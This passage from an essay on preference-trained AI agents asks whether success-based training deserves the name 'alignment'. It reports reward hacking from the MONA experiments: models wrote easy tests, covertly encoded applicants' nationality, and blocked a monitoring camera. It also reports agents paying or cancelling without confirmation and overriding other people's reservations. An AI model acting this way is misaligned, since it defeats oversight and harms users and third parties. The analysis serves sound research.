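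The anchor also preserves bad habits. If people make backups in only 20 percent of cases, the same calculation gives 13 percent, and nothing in the search pushes that figure higher. Even records of careful people can mislead. Someone deleting their own files doesn't stop to ask permission, because they know what they want to keep. An agent that imitates them will delete another person's files without asking. Records of assistants acting on someone else's behalf, including the moments when they asked, would be better, but they are scarcer than logs of people working for themselves.

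### Approval of single steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the future out of the training signal altogether. Their method, described in *MONA* (2025), is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r$ and an overseer's approval $A$:

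$$\max_a \; r(s,a) + A(s,a) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \max_a \; Q(s,a)$$

The overseer thinks ahead and approves of steps that look likely to lead to good outcomes. But the agent gets no reward for consequences the overseer didn't foresee, so it gains nothing by setting up a trick in one step and exploiting it later.

The team tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded the model's tests when the code passed them, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy. In the second, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary. Because the reward was biased, ordinary training taught the model to covertly encode the nationality in the summary. In the third, a gridworld, an agent was supposed to push only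 one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented all three behaviours, although the overseer could not detect them.

In each setting, the agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the agent with ordinary training, as one would expect when the latter exploits its reward. MONA would also have prevented legitimate discoveries of the same form. A move like those AlphaGo Zero found for itself, whose value becomes clear only 50 moves later, would earn no credit unless the overseer already understood it. The approach is better suited to work that people can judge in advance than to work in which the search can evaluate actions more accurately than they can.

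In agent pipelines, MONA replaces the success rate with a forecast by the overseer, which is close to returning to human comparisons. Letting the overseer see how the rollouts ended before approving a step, as a compromise, would weaken the protection because later rewards could then influence the approval. MONA also doesn't prevent harm within a single step. If the overseer doesn't realise that a command deletes a shared folder, the agent earns approval for running it.

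### Teaching agents what their tools do

Approval can also come at run time, when the agent proposes an irreversible action and waits for the user to confirm it. To do this reliably, the agent has to know which actions are irreversible. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (2026), Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office in which every tool declares whether it computes something, reads data, writes data that someone can correct later, or does something permanent. They count sending an email as permanent, because the recipients will have read it.

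These declarations let a program check safety by replaying a run, without a human or a model as judge. A run passes only if the user confirmed every permanent action and the agent read data before changing it, repeated no write that would create a duplicate, and changed nothing it wasn't asked to change. The same rules apply to any tool with a declaration, so nobody has to write a new check for each task.

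Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate correct runs. They then tested it on the office tools and on an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The last column of the table counts payments, cancellations and refunds made without the user's confirmation across the 547 shopping tasks.

| Version | Success, office | Success, shop | Unconfirmed permanent actions, shop |
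|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53% | 74% | 7 |
| Imitation of correct runs | 99% | 83% | 24 |
| The same, with effects in the tool descriptions | 99% | 84% | 19 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 99% | 67% | 5 |

In the office, the untrained model took 94 permanent actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, a serious problem that training removed. In the shop, the trained model was more successful but less careful than the untrained one. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, not before doing anything permanent. The imitation-trained versions paid without asking in roughly half to two-thirds of purchase tasks, and paid again when the user objected to the wording of the answer. Three other small models also confirmed less often in the shop after the same training.

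Telling the model each tool's effect helped only a little, raising the share of purchases that followed a confirmation from 32 to 50 percent. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that the training data needs to include permanent actions under many more names. When they added examples that taught the model to decline requests its tools couldn't serve, unconfirmed actions in the shop rose to 64.

The DPO version is the closest to the pipelines that label actions by success, but its labels depend on whether an action follows the rules. A program took correct runs and replaced one turn with a known mistake, such as deleting an event when the agent should have asked. The original, careful turn was then labeled as preferred, regardless of its success rate. The resulting agent was the most careful of the trained versions, with no safety violations on a harder set of office tasks. However, it completed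 17 percentage points fewer shopping tasks than a version given the same amount of extra training on imitation alone.

When two people shared a first name, no version learned to ask which one the user meant. Success on those tasks stayed at zero, even though some of the pairs marked guessing at missing information as the mistake.

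## Whether this training should be called alignment

A developer who scores actions partly on side effects, caution or a person's approval can fairly claim to be aligning the agent with something people care about. Most agent pipelines score none of these, but papers about them often call the training "alignment" too.

### How the word moved

Researchers built RLHF and DPO to fit models to human comparisons, and they called the result alignment. Others replaced the human comparisons with ones based on value estimates from a planner's search, but they kept the loss function and often still called the result alignment.

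Xie and colleagues begin their 2024 paper by describing the field's shift towards "aligning these models more closely with human values and preferences". Later in the introduction, they explain that tree search lets the current model generate its own preference data "instead of a predetermined set of human preference data". "Preference" means people's choices in the first passage but a ranking by $Q$ in the second. They hope the method will lead to "more robust and aligned" models, but their experiments measure accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense questions.

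In *MCTS-EP*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained agents for simulated household tasks and for WebShop. A search rollout earns 1 for a completed task, 0.5 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise, and one action is preferred to another whenever its estimated value, $Q$, is higher. They describe DPO on the resulting preference pairs as "aligning the policy with task-specific preferences". The preferences are task-specific, but no person expressed them.

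*LearNAT* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses search to teach models to turn questions into database queries. The search splits a hard question into easier ones, and a program checks whether each resulting piece of code belongs to a reference query. The model is then trained on pairs of correct and incorrect steps, with the stated aim of "finer-grained preference alignment".

*Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a section titled "Curriculum DPO for Policy Alignment". The model it trains answers questions about diagrams and figures. A second model scores each reasoning step on criteria such as visual grounding and logical consistency, and the search favours solutions whose weakest score is high, so that fluent logic can't make up for a misread chart. These scores capture more than a success rate, but every criterion concerns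 the quality of the solution.

*SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social conversations, claims more broadly that DPO has worked for "aligning LLM behavior with human preferences across various agent tasks". That description doesn't fit ETO or Agent Q, whose labels came mainly from a shop's scoring software and a success check.

Some papers use more exact wording than "alignment". *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (2025) describes its tree search as "eliminating the need for human expert annotation", which makes clear that people didn't choose the labels. *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* reports results on human preference alignment separately from those on reasoning and planning. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, lists Agent Q under "preference-based optimization".

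### What an agent can be aligned with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, set out six possible targets for alignment and an objection to each. Four of them matter most for agent training:

- Instructions: the agent does what the user told it to do. An agent can follow an instruction too literally, as when King Midas got exactly the golden touch he had asked for.
- Intentions: the agent does what the user meant. It would know not to destroy property on the way, but the user may be misinformed or may intend harm.
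- Interests: the agent does what is objectively good for the user. That can still be wrong, since stealing may be in someone's interest.
- Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them.

Gabriel's other two targets are revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, and the preferences the person would have if rational and informed. Human comparisons come closest to revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that such preferences are not enough for robust value alignment, because people's choices can be misinformed or harmful. Replacing a planner's labels with human ones would therefore not guarantee alignment with values.

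Machine-learning papers often use "aligning" in a narrower technical sense, to mean fitting a model to a dataset of preference pairs, whoever or whatever labelled them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses a related idea, that a model is aligned if its observable behaviour matches what users or developers want. The paper treats this as a form of "Task Reliability", the view that aligning a system just means making it better at carrying out tasks.

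Gabriel also doubts that developers can choose a training method first and add any values they like later. Reinforcement learning suits moral theories that maximize total good, but it fits less well with rights, which a larger total doesn't override. A value estimate has the same limitation because it is an average, so gains elsewhere can outweigh a rights violation even when the reward penalizes violations.

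### Two restaurant bookings

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two at 7:00 on Friday. In one run, the agent books the table and changes nothing else. In another, the account already has a reservation for that evening, so the site rejects the booking. The agent then cancels the old reservation and books the new table. Both runs meet all four of Agent Q's criteria and receive a reward of 1.

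| Sense of "aligned" | Books the right table | Books it and cancels another reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | Yes | Yes, read literally |
| Follows the user's intention | Yes | Probably not |
| Serves the user's interests | Yes, if the dinner is good for the user | Not if the user needed the other reservation |
| Respects moral values | Yes, in an ordinary case | Not if it wrongs someone else |
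| Fits success-based preference data | Yes | Yes |

The second row is uncertain because "intention" has several meanings. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists four: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, and an outcome the user would have endorsed. The instruction didn't mention cancelling the old reservation, but the broader goal of having dinner on Friday supports cancelling it if it was a backup at a second restaurant, though not if it was for a different occasion. The paper argues that the target has to be fixed before the agent acts. Otherwise, a careless cancellation would count as aligned whenever the other dinner happened to fall through.

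Interests and values can also conflict. Suppose an office shares the account and the old reservation was a colleague's. The user gets a table and loses nothing, so the agent has served the user's interests, but it has left the colleague worse off.

The successful booking in the first run is weaker evidence than it appears. An agent that always cancels conflicting reservations behaves perfectly when there are none. If one account in ten has a conflict, nine-tenths of that agent's runs look like the first run. To find out whether the agent follows intentions or respects other people, a developer has to test it in cases where a conflict blocks the booking.

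### The case for the name

Someone who wants to call success-based training "alignment" can argue from three premises:

1. Success is what the user asked for.
2. An agent that fails serves nobody.
3. The optimisation is the same as in training on human comparisons.

The first premise holds if the verifier matches the request. It mostly does for the restaurant booking, and the developer wrote the criteria before the run, so nobody can adjust them afterwards. But the premise supports calling this training alignment only if alignment means following instructions. The user asked for a table without specifying what the agent may do to get one.

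The second premise is the best reason to count success as part of alignment. An assistant that respects every reservation but never books a table isn't much use, and an agent that misunderstands the request can't follow the user's intention. Success is therefore necessary for alignment, but it isn't sufficient, because an agent that hoards tables for resale needs the same skills as one that books a family's birthday dinner.

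The third premise is true of the DPO loss, but it would also justify calling training "alignment" when it teaches a model to do what people rejected. A developer could train such a model by swapping every "preferred" and "dispreferred" label in a dataset of human preferences, without changing the optimisation. The loss can fit a model to anyone's preferences or to nobody's, so using it can't establish that the result is aligned with people.

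Defenders of the name could also argue that developers already use "alignment" for training on the many DPO datasets labelled by language models, so it is inconsistent to object only when a tree search supplies the labels. That is fair, but it supports using the word more carefully in both cases. A language-model judge may at least penalize a rude or dangerous answer, because it has learned from text in which people object to such things, whereas a success check does so only if someone programmed it to.

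### The case against the name

A success-based label doesn't account for anything the agent does that the user didn't ask for. In the second booking, the run would score 1 whether the cancelled reservation was a spare or a wedding dinner.

The word "alignment" gives readers reason to expect more than training on a planner's preferences. According to LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, people commonly describe the alignment problem as making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states that RLHF aligns a model's behaviour "with human values and desires". A student who learned the word there and then read that developers had aligned an agent through preference optimisation would naturally assume that people had compared its actions. According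 to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), the word evokes moral harmony between AI and people in public debate, while researchers usually put it into practice through narrow proxies such as preference learning.

One reply is that specialists know the technical sense of "alignment" and can look up the reward. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that search works best on tasks with reliable verification, such as mathematics and program synthesis. On those tasks a correct answer is most of what the user wants, so the loose wording does little harm in a paper on school mathematics. It is riskier for an agent with access to accounts and files. An office manager who reads that an agent is aligned may let it cancel reservations without checking whether its training ever penalized a wrongful cancellation.

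A harder objection is that human comparisons can also miss harm that the task doesn't mention. A person who compares two confirmation screens won't see that one run cancelled a reservation. Whether the name "alignment" fits therefore depends on whether the labels can reflect such harm, not on whether a person supplied them. A person who saw the full history of both runs could mark down the one with the cancellation, but a success rate would reflect it only if the verifier checked for it.

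By this standard, some automatically labelled training has a better claim to be called alignment. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents on pairs of runs that are both assumed to complete the task but differ in how well they respect a user's privacy preference. The paper defines its labels by "privacy alignment rather than task success". *STAIR* also qualifies, because its search scores include safety. In both cases, "alignment" refers to a concern that can change the label, but it covers only that concern, so the phone agent's privacy labels wouldn't protect a colleague's reservation.

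### Amplification instead of search

AlphaGo Zero's training loop has also been a model for alignment research in the stronger sense. In October 2017, the month DeepMind announced the program, Paul Christiano compared it with his own proposal for capability amplification. He reasoned that if researchers could replace the search with an improvement step that preserved a policy's alignment, the same loop might produce a system both powerful and aligned.

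He added that tree search wouldn't qualify if the aim was a simple goal in the real world. As with the calendar agent, stronger optimisation makes a mistake in the goal more harmful. It seemed more promising to him to let a policy that was already close to aligned think for longer. Agent Q's restaurant bookings are almost exactly the case he excluded, because they combine tree search with a simple goal on a live website.

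*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the proposal into a training method called iterated amplification. A person $H$ answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the current model $X$, and combining the answers. The person and the copies together form the improved system, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, and $X$ learns to give the same answers alone. The new $X$ then helps the person with harder questions.

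In amplification, a person handling the booking might ask one copy of the model whether the account has other reservations, another who made them, and a third whether the restaurant has a table at 7:30. The person would then decide whether to cancel anything, and the model would learn from that decision. In expert iteration, the search would try cancelling and record whether the booking went through. Christiano and his co-authors call the "lack of an external objective" the key difference between the two methods. In amplification, the goal is implicit in how the person divides the question and combines the answers.

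The experiments by Christiano and colleagues show that the loop can learn, but not that it preserves human values. The five tasks were algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program replaced the person. The model learned from tens of thousands of examples of splitting up a question, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved questions. They acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up messy real-world tasks in the same way.

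Amplification also gives up the correction that an external objective provides. In Go, the result of each game corrects the network when its estimates are wrong. In amplification, a person's mistaken judgement or a wrong answer from one of the copies can pass into the next model, with no final score to reveal it.

### Capability and alignment in Go

People measure both capability and alignment in Go by games won, so they seldom separate the two. AlexMennen (2018) distinguished them in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. A program that tries to win but loses to moderately skilled players is aligned but not very capable. If a program instead searches skilfully for positions that an arbitrary value network rates highly, it is capable but badly aligned, because it is very good at achieving something other than winning.

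AlphaGo Zero can temporarily resemble the second program. If its network overrates a bad position, the search favors moves that lead to it. But the search also explores what follows from that position, which corrects the rating. AlexMennen concludes that search improves both capability and alignment, while distillation makes both slightly worse because the network copies the search imperfectly. Training works because the gains from search outweigh these losses.

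For an office agent, search corrects mistakes in the planner's estimates but not gaps in the verifier. Search can therefore align the agent more closely with the verifier while making it treat other people worse.

### Capability gains reported as alignment

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used the title word to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They tested how easily this could happen by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. They combined each model's results on 12 capability tests, in areas such as mathematics and medical knowledge, into one score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of 26 chat models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical.

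Scores on two common alignment benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, at 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The alignment scores followed capability partly because people prefer smarter assistants. Among the arguments against alignment research, the paper lists the complaint that current practice is "business alignment" because it reduces human values to preferences about business tasks such as summarising and writing code.

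Chatbot Arena's result suggests that human votes can mostly track skill, so they can't be assumed to measure alignment. A success rate measures skill by definition, rather than merely correlating with it, so a developer who presents a higher one as better alignment is confusing skill with alignment.

A developer could reply that a safety property is still real when it improves with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but they object to crediting safety research with progress that larger models would have brought anyway.

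Later work also suggests that general capability explains less of the variation in agent safety than in scores on those two benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on which organisation had made them. Within organisations, the correlation between capability and safety averaged $-0.14$ on a measure of misalignment and $+0.26$ on resistance to jailbreaks, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes improvements in capability and safety as only partly correlated. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that completes more tasks is also safer.

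A single safety score can't replace the success rate either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that such scores involve a judgement about harm, so a capable model may rate worse than a weak one simply because it can help design a weapon. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models similarly, while tests of refusal or bias often disagreed. The paper notes that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad.

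In the restaurant agent's case, a combined claim can hide unrequested cancellations. Suppose one request in ten involves a conflicting reservation. Before training, the agent leaves the old reservation alone and fails those requests, but succeeds on 95 percent of the others, for an overall success rate of 85.5 percent. After training, it cancels any conflicting reservation and succeeds on 95 percent of all requests. A report that alignment training had raised success by 9.5 points would give the correct number, but the whole gain would come from cancelling reservations. Reporting unrequested cancellations separately would show that they rose from none to one request in ten.
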